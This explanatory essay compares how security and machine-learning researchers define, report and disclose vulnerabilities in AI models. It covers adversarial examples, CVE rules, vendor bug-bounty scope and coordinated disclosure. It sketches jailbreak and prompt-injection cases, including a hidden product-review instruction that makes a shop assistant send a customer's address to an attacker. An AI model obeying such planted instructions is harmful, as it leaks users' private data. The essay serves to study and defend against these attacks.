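# How security and machine learning researchers handle vulnerabilities in AI models

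## Two research communities and how they came to study the same weaknesses

A vulnerability in an AI model is a weakness that lets someone make the system break a security property or safeguard that its developer meant it to keep. Researchers look for these weaknesses by attacking models, and much of the published work comes from two academic communities. Computer security researchers also study browsers, phones, networks and malicious software. Machine learning researchers design and analyse the models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the two communities often attack the same models in much the same ways, but they typically differ on whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing, what to release, how to describe an attacker and when to believe that a defence works.

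In both fields, conference papers count for more than journal articles. Security researchers aim to publish at four conferences (the "security venues"): the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The leading machine learning conferences (the "ML venues") are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

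### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. The classifier then labelled every altered picture in the printed set as an ostrich.

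A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a company might train a homework tutor to explain long division but never give the answers. A pupil could jailbreak it by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud.

Prompt injection works through material that a model reads on someone's behalf. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe from a web page that contains a hidden instruction telling AI systems to finish with a poem about cats, and the assistant adds the poem to its summary. The attacker is whoever wrote the page and the victim is the user, whereas the person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user.

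In its advice to authors of machine learning papers, USENIX lists all three as attacks, alongside older ones such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model stealing.

### How papers get judged

A paper under review at a security venue is normally visible only to the people judging it, and a rejected paper stays private unless its authors publish it. In its call for papers for the 2027 symposium, USENIX requires reviewers to keep each submission confidential, along with any accompanying code and data. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy publishes a "meta-review" of fewer than 500 words, but only for papers it accepts. The meta-review gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any concerns that remain, and the authors may add a reply.

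The ML venues, including NeurIPS (2026), ICML and ICLR, run their reviewing on a website called OpenReview. NeurIPS normally makes a rejected paper public only if its authors agree. ICLR makes much more public. The timetable for its 2027 conference sets the submission deadline at 16 September 2026 and the public release of reviews at 29 October. For the next two weeks, anyone with an account can comment publicly under their own name. Decisions come on 9 December, and the organisers then reveal who wrote each submission, including the rejected ones. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline cannot delete it. An ICLR submission that describes an attack on a working product is therefore public about six weeks before the decision on it, which matters for both disclosure and embargoes.

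ICLR's programme chairs defend the policy as fair to reviewers. They argue that authors who ask a stranger to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome.

During review, authors and reviewers are supposed to be anonymous to each other, as they are at the security venues, but that anonymity failed in the 2026 round. ICLR (2026) reported that a malicious user had exploited OpenReview's programming interface to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately. ICLR identified and banned the person who had spread the names. The flaw was an ordinary software vulnerability, of the kind security researchers have handled for decades, in the system that machine learning researchers use to review one another's work.

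Preprints reduce the difference between confidential and open review. A preprint is a paper posted online by its authors, usually on the server arXiv, without waiting for a committee's decision. All three conferences discussed above allow preprints. USENIX also lets authors give talks and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review, and warns them only against publicity that seems timed to reveal their identities to reviewers. IEEE S&P asks authors not to advertise their results widely. In machine learning, *A more open process*, by the organisers of ICLR's blog post track, calls reviewing papers already on arXiv "an overwhelmingly common practice". Confidential review therefore restricts reviewers far more than authors, and a security paper can be public for months before any committee accepts it.

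The larger difference may be in what reviewers reward. At USENIX, a paper on machine learning must include a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they want, know and can do. USENIX also expects the paper to discuss how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness must involve an adversary who means to disrupt the system, so work on coping with accidental noise in the data is out of scope. IEEE S&P accepts theory if the authors make a convincing case that it matters in practice.

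ICLR judges papers on correctness and significance, and counts a finding as significant if it is "new, unexpected, and important". Its chairs call significance entirely subjective, a matter of a community's shared taste. NeurIPS has a category for papers whose main contribution is proof, and another for promising ideas too large to validate in one paper. A strange but harmless behaviour that no one can yet explain could make an excellent ICLR paper, but the chairs of USENIX Security might reject it without sending it to reviewers.

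Both communities make it somewhat harder for the other to submit work. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counts 19,809 submissions and 5,343 acceptances. To slow the growth, ICLR's organisers now allow each author only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Authors qualify by publishing at listed venues in machine learning, language, vision and robotics. The list includes none of the four security venues, so a team that has published only at USENIX Security and ACM CCS counts as a team of newcomers. The chairs concede that the rule may constrain established researchers from neighbouring fields. On the security side, the 2027 *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS, a smaller conference, discourages submissions that focus primarily on blockchains or machine learning.

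### From spam filters to chatbots

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces research on attacking machine learning to work on spam filters, ten years before the image classifier research of around 2014 that many newcomers assume came first. A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the total is too high. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past such a filter while keeping the message readable. The sender misspells the words that count most heavily against the message, or adds innocent ones.

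Spammers had worked out much of this for themselves. They put their text inside images to get past filters that read text, then covered the images with noise once filters could extract text from them. Spam researchers therefore had a real opponent who adapted to whatever they built, and did not have to imagine one.

Security researchers brought the subject to machine learning conferences early. In 2007 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. The two communities also met at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. It held its tenth edition in 2017 and its eighteenth in October 2025, alongside ACM CCS, according to AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*.

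The decisive security paper grew out of a mistaken guess about why an attack failed. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. According to Biggio and Roli, the pair's most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier, one that does more than add up weights. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. Battista Biggio and his colleagues suspected that the attack was too weak because it suited linear classifiers. That September they presented a stronger attack, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors.

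The paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues posted as a preprint only in 2017, opens with a model of the adversary. It sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and power to change the input. In one scenario the attacker knows everything about the classifier. In another the attacker knows its type and which features it uses, and has to train a stand-in on data from elsewhere. The setting imposes limits too: an attacker can add content to a PDF but cannot feasibly remove any. Within those limits the attacker solves a problem of this form:

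minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ D

Here x is the original malicious file, x′ the altered one, g the classifier's score for maliciousness, d a measure of how far apart the two files are, and D the most change the attacker can make. The attacker finds x′ by repeatedly changing the file in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The method works on any classifier whose score varies smoothly enough to have such a direction, including neural networks.

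Three months later Szegedy and his co-authors, most of them at Google and New York University, reached nearly the same mathematics from somewhere else. They wanted to know what neural networks learn. The first half of their paper has nothing to do with errors; it asks whether single units inside a network carry meaning. Then they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected, by Biggio and Roli's account, to see visible changes to the object or its background. They saw almost nothing. Their problem, in simplified form, was:

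minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

where x is the image, r the change, ‖r‖ its size, f the classifier and l some wrong label. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 (on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, and yet the network still got 51% of them right. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on entirely different data. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for these inputs, but nobody in their paper attacks anything. They write of blind spots and counter-intuitive properties, and suggest training on the altered images to make networks generalise better.

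The formula from Biggio and his colleagues limits how much the attacker may change and finds the worst result, while the one from Szegedy and his colleagues fixes the result and finds the smallest change. The smallest change is the natural measure of a network's stability, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. Biggio and his colleagues point out that a file that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to catch, because the defender can move the boundary slightly. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they should involve minimal changes.

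A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input features by a weight and adds up the results. Nudging every feature by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With thousands of pixels, these small nudges add up to a large change. The spam researchers had been exploiting the same weakness in linear filters for a decade, using words instead of pixels.

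"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used altered images to improve training. Training a network on a mix of ordinary and altered digits cut its error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, the kind of gain highlighted in the abstract. A larger network trained the same way misread 17.9% of altered digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model without that training. For machine learning researchers, that was real progress. A security researcher would notice that some altered digits still got through, and that an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

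Biggio and Roli both signed the 2013 evasion paper, so their account is partly a claim to have been first. But the dates support them, and they note that Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both of the image papers, has himself described the two discoveries as starting from different premises. By their count, researchers posted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote, many of them reinventing techniques that security researchers already had. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google, observed in a talk at AISec that early work on evasion had considered how much effort an attack takes, and that most recent work did not. He attributed this to the popularity of image classifiers, whose inputs anyone can alter almost instantly (Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*).

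Language models then made attacking much easier. The image attacks required gradients and some programming, but anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing. Once developers let models read web pages and email, strangers could also attack them through prompt injection. Both communities took up the subject. "Large Language Models" was the most common keyword at ICLR 2026, appearing on 1,053 papers by Paper Copilot's count, and USENIX uses a prompt injection paper it accepted as its example of work on the security of machine learning.

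### People who belong to both

Many researchers work under the norms of both communities, so speaking of two cultures is a simplification. The comparison describes typical norms, meaning the rules of the venues and the habits that have grown up around them. The 2013 evasion paper, though security-minded, appeared at ECML PKDD, a machine learning conference. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to organise a 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, co-wrote two much-cited papers on defences that fail, which appeared at ICML and NeurIPS. Papernot, a machine learning researcher by most measures, is a programme chair of IEEE S&P for 2027.

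The overlap between the two fields has had its own conference since 2023, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). The call for papers for its first edition, which the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department passed on to its students (UW ECE, 2022), invited "systematization of knowledge" papers, a familiar form at security venues that critically reorganises what a field already knows. The call also covered fairness and interpretability, two mainstays of machine learning research. The fourth edition took place in Munich in March 2026, with the security researcher Konrad Rieck as one of two programme chairs (BIFOLD, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*). SaTML has already influenced an older venue, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which based its 2027 rules for authors' use of generative AI on SaTML's. Still, one of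 the conference's stated aims is to help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" (IEEE SaTML, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*), which suggests that such a community does not yet exist.

There is little evidence about how individuals think. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. It found that worry about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

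The complaints researchers made at the 2022 seminar did not divide neatly by field either. *Security of Machine Learning*, the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, summarises a talk by Fabio Pierazzi, who faulted security researchers for borrowing a standard machine learning test without allowing for the way malicious software changes over time. Giovanni Apruzzese said that top security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly for missing details about its datasets. The details were in the appendix, which apparently no reviewer had read. He said that leading venues accepted other papers that described their data very briefly, because everyone knew the benchmarks, and he gave examples from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as well as ACM CCS.

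## What counts as a vulnerability in a model

Disclosure rules apply to vulnerabilities, so a researcher who has made a model misbehave first has to decide whether the misbehaviour is one. A common starting point is the definition used by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with security holes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition, under which a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is a decision about who may do what with a system. It usually protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data or the system's behaviour) or availability (the system keeps working).

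Under this definition, a vulnerability can come from a design decision or a change in the world around the system, not only from a programming mistake. Allen Householder, one of Spring's co-authors, has pointed out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. Similarly, nobody could exploit an image classifier by putting a sticker on a stop sign until carmakers put classifiers in cars.

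### Flaws, limitations and misuse

"Flaw" is a wider word. It covers any unwanted behaviour, including faults that need no attacker. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening date for a bridge has a flaw, but nobody has broken into anything. (The research lab Transluce also separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws.)

A known limitation is a weakness that the developer admits and does not promise to prevent, such as a translation app's trouble with poetry. Admitting a weakness does not always excuse it. A leak of customers' addresses does not become a limitation because the company mentions it in the manual.

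Misuse means using a working feature for a bad purpose. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) gives the example of a spell-checker. It will correct the grammar of an abusive letter, and nobody expects its maker to prevent that.

A jailbreak is harder to classify because the model is designed to write text on request. It is a vulnerability if the security policy includes the developer's safeguards, but misuse if the policy covers only data and access.

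### What a CVE identifier assumes

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public list of security vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788 for a vulnerability in some versions of the Apache web server. The first identifiers appeared in 1999, and by August 2020 there were about 140,000. Software companies, researchers and coordinating bodies assign them under common rules.

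Security teams base much of their work on these identifiers. When a scanner finds an old version of Apache on a server, it looks up the entries for that version and flags it for an update. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones in the National Vulnerability Database, which lists only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. Security teams can easily overlook a weakness that has no identifier.

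A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes general kinds of mistake. One entry is "buffer overflow", where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Thousands of products could each have their own CVE entry for an overflow. By 2020 the CWE list had an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs poorly.

In the CVE system, a vulnerability belongs to a product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, require every record to name at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, the version or the date. The record should also name the versions that contain a fix. Two flaws that a developer could fix separately count as two vulnerabilities and should get two identifiers.

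The CVE Program's rules recommend assigning an identifier to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, and they cover products that no longer receive repairs. They also forbid refusing an identifier solely because the product uses AI. The CVE Program (2024) presented this policy at a workshop under the slogan "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

Another rule, which may matter more for models, is that getting past an "inherently imperfect" method of detection should not normally count as a vulnerability. A spam filter is expected to miss some spam, for example, so missing one message is not a vulnerability. The exceptions are when the method is fundamentally ineffective or when one implementation of it has a specific vulnerability.

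People who work with the CVE list tend to look for the fault in the software around a model. In October 2025 a working group showed the CVE Board a draft playbook on when problems in AI products, including prompt injection, should get identifiers (CVE Board, 2025). The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA takes the same position in the title of its blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

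### A vulnerability in an algorithm

In March 2020 CERT/CC tried treating a weakness of machine learning as an ordinary vulnerability. It published an advisory covering every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The advisory was in effect about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. Making one took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. One example CERT/CC cites is a closed-course demonstration in which stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes.

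The weakness did not fit the usual form of an advisory. CERT/CC usually lists the affected vendors, but it notified and listed none here because the problem was generic. The severity score fields contain zeros. CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended surrounding the model with other protections and training it on altered inputs, which makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

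Three of the note's four authors then joined April Galyardt in a thought experiment about what would happen if this weakness got a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues began by scoring its severity. The standard scoring system rates the reasonable worst case. An attacker could plausibly automate the attack and carry it out over the internet, without a password or any action by the victim. The damage could spread from the classifier to a car that relies on it. Even if no secrets leak, these assumptions give the maximum score of 10.0. They thought the score was probably unreasonable and suspected that the scoring system was at fault, since "reasonable worst case" means little for an algorithm that people use in thousands of ways.

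Next they applied the 2020 edition of the CVE rules line by line. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could confirm the problem. But an acceptable error rate might count as a security policy, and an attacker could violate it by deliberately feeding a system rare inputs. The number of identifiers depended on whether the faulty function could be used securely. Floating-point arithmetic has well-known errors, but there is a secure way to use it, so each program that uses it carelessly gets its own identifier. Nobody knew of a secure way to use gradient descent, so all classifiers trained with it would share a single identifier. They concluded that the weakness qualified for one under a literal reading of the rules.

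Several of the authors and their colleagues at CERT/CC disagreed with that result because they considered the problem a general weakness, better suited to the CWE list. An algorithm has no owner, and some classifiers never see input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but in this case there was no fix to install. The paper makes no final recommendation.

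Spring and colleagues repeated the exercise with particular trained models, which are much more like products. Other researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely available object detectors. Spring's team imagined an identifier for this attack, "CVE-tee". The detectors had definite versions and had been available for years. Their users could also take specific steps against the attack, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool.

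CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent. It describes a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID that the company fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

At the time, an attacker who knew a model's defences could beat any trained model, so every released model would have an open vulnerability identifier from its first day. The authors worried that researchers might see this as a black mark and stop sharing their models. They also expected disagreement over when to disclose attacks, because machine learning researchers usually published them without warning anyone first.

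The case for assigning an identifier is stronger for the T-shirt than for the algorithm. An identifier is useful when a particular group of people can learn from it that they need to act, and the owners of those detectors needed to act.

### Are AI vulnerabilities special?

The argument that AI vulnerabilities are special starts from the fact that models learn their behaviour through training. A programmer can usually trace an ordinary bug to a few lines of code and rewrite them, but a trained model may have no faulty line to find. Its outputs are also probabilistic, so the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Repairs are expensive and incomplete. If all this is true, AI vulnerabilities need their own reporting rules.

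Lohn and Hoffman (2022) made an early version of this argument in *Securing AI*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They described a competition to make an image classifier resist small alterations to images. The winning entry reduced the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62% and required extra training on more than a billion images, yet the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. They also reported that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided against retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

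Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, who would have to decide which risks to accept. They therefore wanted disclosures to give users ways to reduce the danger, even when no patch existed.

Two of the other differences they listed apply less well today. They thought that many models would be tailored to individual users, so an attack on one person's copy might fail on another's. Today huge numbers of people use the same few models on companies' servers. They also considered attacks on machine learning too unreliable to be very useful in practice. They were thinking of attacks such as painting a missile launcher to fool a camera from every angle and in every light. Typing a jailbreak into a chatbot involves none of those difficulties.

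On the opposing view, a vulnerability is any flaw that lets someone violate the security policy, whatever the mechanism. SQL injection, for example, is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site runs them. Piao, Li and Woods point out that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or by prompt injection. Existing reporting rules would therefore already cover AI.

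Defenders of this view can also answer the point about repairs, because many vulnerabilities in ordinary security have no clean fix. Lohn and Hoffman themselves mention Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors whose fixes took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down. When the WannaCry attack hit in 2017, hospitals in Britain's National Health Service were still running Windows XP and had no patch for the vulnerability it used.

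CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop for specialists on this question in July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants accepted most of the differences but did not think they were large enough to justify separate processes. Some thought AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than software bugs in important ways. Lohn and Spring helped organise the workshop, so its conclusions are not fully independent of their earlier papers.

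Musser and colleagues added another difference, unrelated to repair, which is deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses make facial recognition less reliable, and so do glasses designed to make the system mistake the wearer for someone else. Both change what the camera sees, but only the glasses designed for impersonation look like an attack.

### Four cases

Suppose a shop's AI assistant can look up customers' details, and an attacker hides an instruction in a product review. When another customer asks about the product, the assistant reads the review and sends that customer's address to the attacker. This attack, called prompt injection, breaches confidentiality, so it clearly exploits a vulnerability. The model's tendency to obey hidden instructions may be very hard to remove, but the shop can update its software to stop the assistant from sending data to strangers.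 The CVE system is well suited to ordinary software fixes like this one.

A universal jailbreak, which works across most kinds of forbidden request, does not necessarily expose anyone's data. The user attacks a safeguard in their own session, and any harm falls on people outside it. Whether this violates a security property depends on whether the security policy includes refusing dangerous requests. If a developer has promised that its model will not help people build weapons, it seems fair to hold the developer to that promise. The CVE rule on imperfect detection would probably exclude a jailbreak that works only occasionally. A universal jailbreak has a stronger case for being counted as a vulnerability, because it suggests that the whole safeguard is ineffective. The difficulty of repair also matters most for universal jailbreaks, because retraining against one version of the attack may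 leave others working.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. If a model makes up the opening date of a bridge, that is a flaw but not a vulnerability on either view, because there is no attacker and no broken security policy. If a stranger could plant the wrong date through a web page that the model reads, that would be an integrity problem, and therefore a security problem.

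Whether an adversarial example counts as a vulnerability depends on the classifier's job. Altering a road sign to mislead a car violates a policy, while altering a handwritten digit in a laboratory does not. The malicious PDF files that Biggio and his colleagues disguised in 2013 are harder to classify. They defeated the detector's purpose, but the CVE rule on imperfect detection would normally exclude them. Security specialists therefore do not always go by the violated property alone, and they have long made allowances for defences that everyone expects to fail sometimes.

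The violated property is still the better test of whether something is a vulnerability, provided the developer has written down what the model is supposed to prevent. How models learn matters more afterwards, when someone has to confirm the problem, repair it and check that the repair worked.

### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied what companies count as a vulnerability in practice. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and collected their public policies on reporting vulnerabilities up to August 2025. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors (36%), not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within a stated scope. Another 16% accepted reports under a published policy but didn't pay for them, and the remaining 21 vendors gave only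 a contact address or similar channel.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks at all. Companies that supply the underlying models did better: 48% mentioned them, and only 8% had no reporting channel. The policies that did mention AI treated different problems very differently. These are some of the counts:

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
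| Acting without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is clear enough. Vendors readily accept reports that name a familiar security property, and they usually reject jailbreaks and hallucinations. They also look after their own interests, since nine of the 10 policies that mention model extraction, which threatens the vendor's intellectual property, put it in scope. Only three of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaking, which mostly threatens other people, do the same.

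Eight vendors excluded problems for lack of demonstrable impact, the most common reason. Seven said the behaviour was expected; the travel company Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five objected that reports were hard to reproduce, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

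The argument about the user's own session is reasonable if only other users need protection, but much weaker if the model could help someone hurt people who have never used it. Infeasibility is a better reason for not paying than for denying that a vulnerability exists. A company that paid for every rewording of a jailbreak might never stop paying, but it would still want to know about them.

OpenAI, GitHub and six other vendors excluded AI problems from their reward programmes but offered another way to report them, such as a form or an email address. Anthropic extended its bounty to safeguards. Of the 33 programmes that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid their usual rates, nine paid more than they did for most comparable bugs, and four paid less.

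A vendor's lack of a specific AI policy does not show that it thinks AI vulnerabilities fit its existing rules. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors do think this, since 82% have no such policy, but 96 of those 216 vendors have no reporting channel at all, so they have no existing rules to apply. Lacking an AI policy also does not always mean that a vendor will refuse to fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

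The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. This gap does not prove that vendors have the wrong priorities, because the database depends heavily on news reports and public submissions. An offensive chatbot is likely to appear in it, but a data leak that a company quietly fixes is not.

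Academic security research had much the same technical focus as the policies. More than half the papers examined dealt with problems like adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model extraction. The abstract puts the number of articles at 260, but the methods section describes 359 papers from four security conferences, so this comparison is rougher than the one between policies.

Vendors were often slow to respond to research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues found in any policy came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Policies have since changed much faster, with more than 15 companies revising their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025. Researchers therefore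 need to check a vendor's current scope before they rely on it.

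## Telling the developer before publishing

Security researchers argued for decades over whether someone who finds a vulnerability should tell the developer, the public, both or nobody. Most eventually settled on telling the developer first and publishing later. Machine learning venues have adopted a much looser version of this approach.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Suppose a researcher discovers that any guest of a hotel chain can use its app to unlock other guests' rooms. She could keep this secret, perhaps telling the chain but never the public. She could choose full disclosure and publish everything at once, so that the chain, its guests and burglars can all find out on the same day. Or she could choose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the chain, giving it time to repair the app, and publishing on a date that the two have agreed or that she has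 announced. Several conferences still use an older name for this, "responsible disclosure".

The argument over secrecy is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of the most respected locks in London, and some people complained that he was giving lessons to burglars. A book based on his work, published two years later, argued that burglars already knew more about picking locks than he could teach them.

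Computer security researchers at first reported vulnerabilities in near secrecy. The US government funded the creation of CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet. Researchers reported vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, its staff passed the reports to vendors, and the public usually heard nothing until there was a fix. Some vendors were slow to fix vulnerabilities, since those the public didn't know about did them little harm. Frustrated researchers began publishing the details, many of them on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. This gave vendors a reason to move faster, but attackers could also read the list.

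A compromise took shape around 2000, when the hacker Rain Forest Puppy published a policy of writing to a program's maintainer first and staying quiet as long as the maintainer kept talking to him. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy". In 2010 Microsoft proposed calling the practice of telling vendors first "coordinated" rather than "responsible" disclosure, partly because "responsible" implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. By then researchers were giving vendors a head start, and vendors accepted that researchers would publish even if they objected. Researchers now use full disclosure mainly as a last resort when vendors don't answer.

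### Why tell the developer first?

In USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), the rules for that year's symposium, the organisers base their disclosure policy on two risks. Publishing a vulnerability before there is a fix gives attackers knowledge they can use to hurt people, but attackers may also find it by themselves if researchers stay silent. Because fixes take time, the organisers conclude that researchers should get the repair started as early as possible, which normally means telling the developer as soon as they discover the problem.

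This argument assumes that attackers may also find the vulnerability, that the developer can do something about it, and that publishing early exposes users. People have disputed all three assumptions.

**Attackers may find the vulnerability too.** For example, a bug in OpenReview exposed the identities of ICLR reviewers, and someone exploited it before the people who could fix it knew that it existed. ICLR learned of the bug at 10:09 am on 27 November 2025, and OpenReview had fixed it by 11:10. An hour later, the organisers heard that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions was already in circulation.

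This kind of overlap may be rare, however. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. That figure comes from conventional software, where finding a vulnerability can take a specialist weeks. If it held everywhere, a few months of silence would usually do little harm. But huge numbers of people try experimental requests on the same few chatbots every day, so two of them are probably much more likely to find the same jailbreak. An attack that needs access to the inner workings of an obscure classifier, on the other hand, may interest only its author.

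Developers can act on a vulnerability once they know about it, but their responses vary. *Bad Characters* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot, showed that characters invisible to a human reader could badly disrupt systems that process language, including commercial ones from Microsoft and Google. The companies responded weakly to the researchers' report. Later that year, Boucher and Anderson reported a related problem called Trojan Source, in which hidden characters make a program's code look harmless to a human reviewer. All 19 software suppliers they contacted acknowledged the report, and nine committed to releasing a patch.

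The companies probably did not see strange output from a translation system as a security problem, whereas people who maintain programming tools are used to security reports and know what to do with them. This seems a more likely explanation for the difference than the difficulty of repairing models, because Boucher and his colleagues recommended cleaning up text before it reaches the model, an ordinary software fix that needs no retraining.

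Sometimes there is no fix, or nobody in particular to tell, as CERT/CC found with classifiers trained by gradient descent. The developer of an open-weight model can release a repaired version but cannot change copies already downloaded. For vulnerabilities that affect many organisations, USENIX suggests reporting through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. This solves the problem of finding everyone who needs to be told, but it doesn't help when nobody knows how to fix the vulnerability.

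Early publication exposes users. Defenders of full disclosure reply that users are already exposed and that secrecy only stops them from protecting themselves. A hotel guest who knows that the app that unlocks the doors is faulty can put a chair against the door. With AI models, how well users can protect themselves depends on who they are. Someone chatting with a model on a company's website can do little about a vulnerability except stop using the model. But a shop that has built an assistant on the same model can, once told of the vulnerability, cut off the assistant's access to customers' addresses the same day.

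Publication also lets other researchers work on defences. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a paper by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues for ACM CCS 2026, reports a similar point from a junior researcher, who opposed rejecting highly promising work that had used unethical methods because rejection leaves the authors to find a remedy alone. Most of the other interviewees disagreed. Other researchers can usually still work on defences if the paper is published after the developer has been told.

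Many machine learning papers put no users at risk. If researchers train a classifier on public photographs and then fool it, there are no customers to protect and no other developer to tell. If the same attack also works on a product, there is a reason to tell that product's developer before publishing.

Telling the developer about a vulnerability and waiting to publish it have to be justified separately. A private report usually takes little more effort than an email, so it is worth sending even if there is only a small chance of a repair. Waiting keeps the information from everyone who could have used it, so it is justified only if there is a real chance that the developer will use the time. If the developer doesn't respond, the case for waiting weakens much more than the case for telling them.

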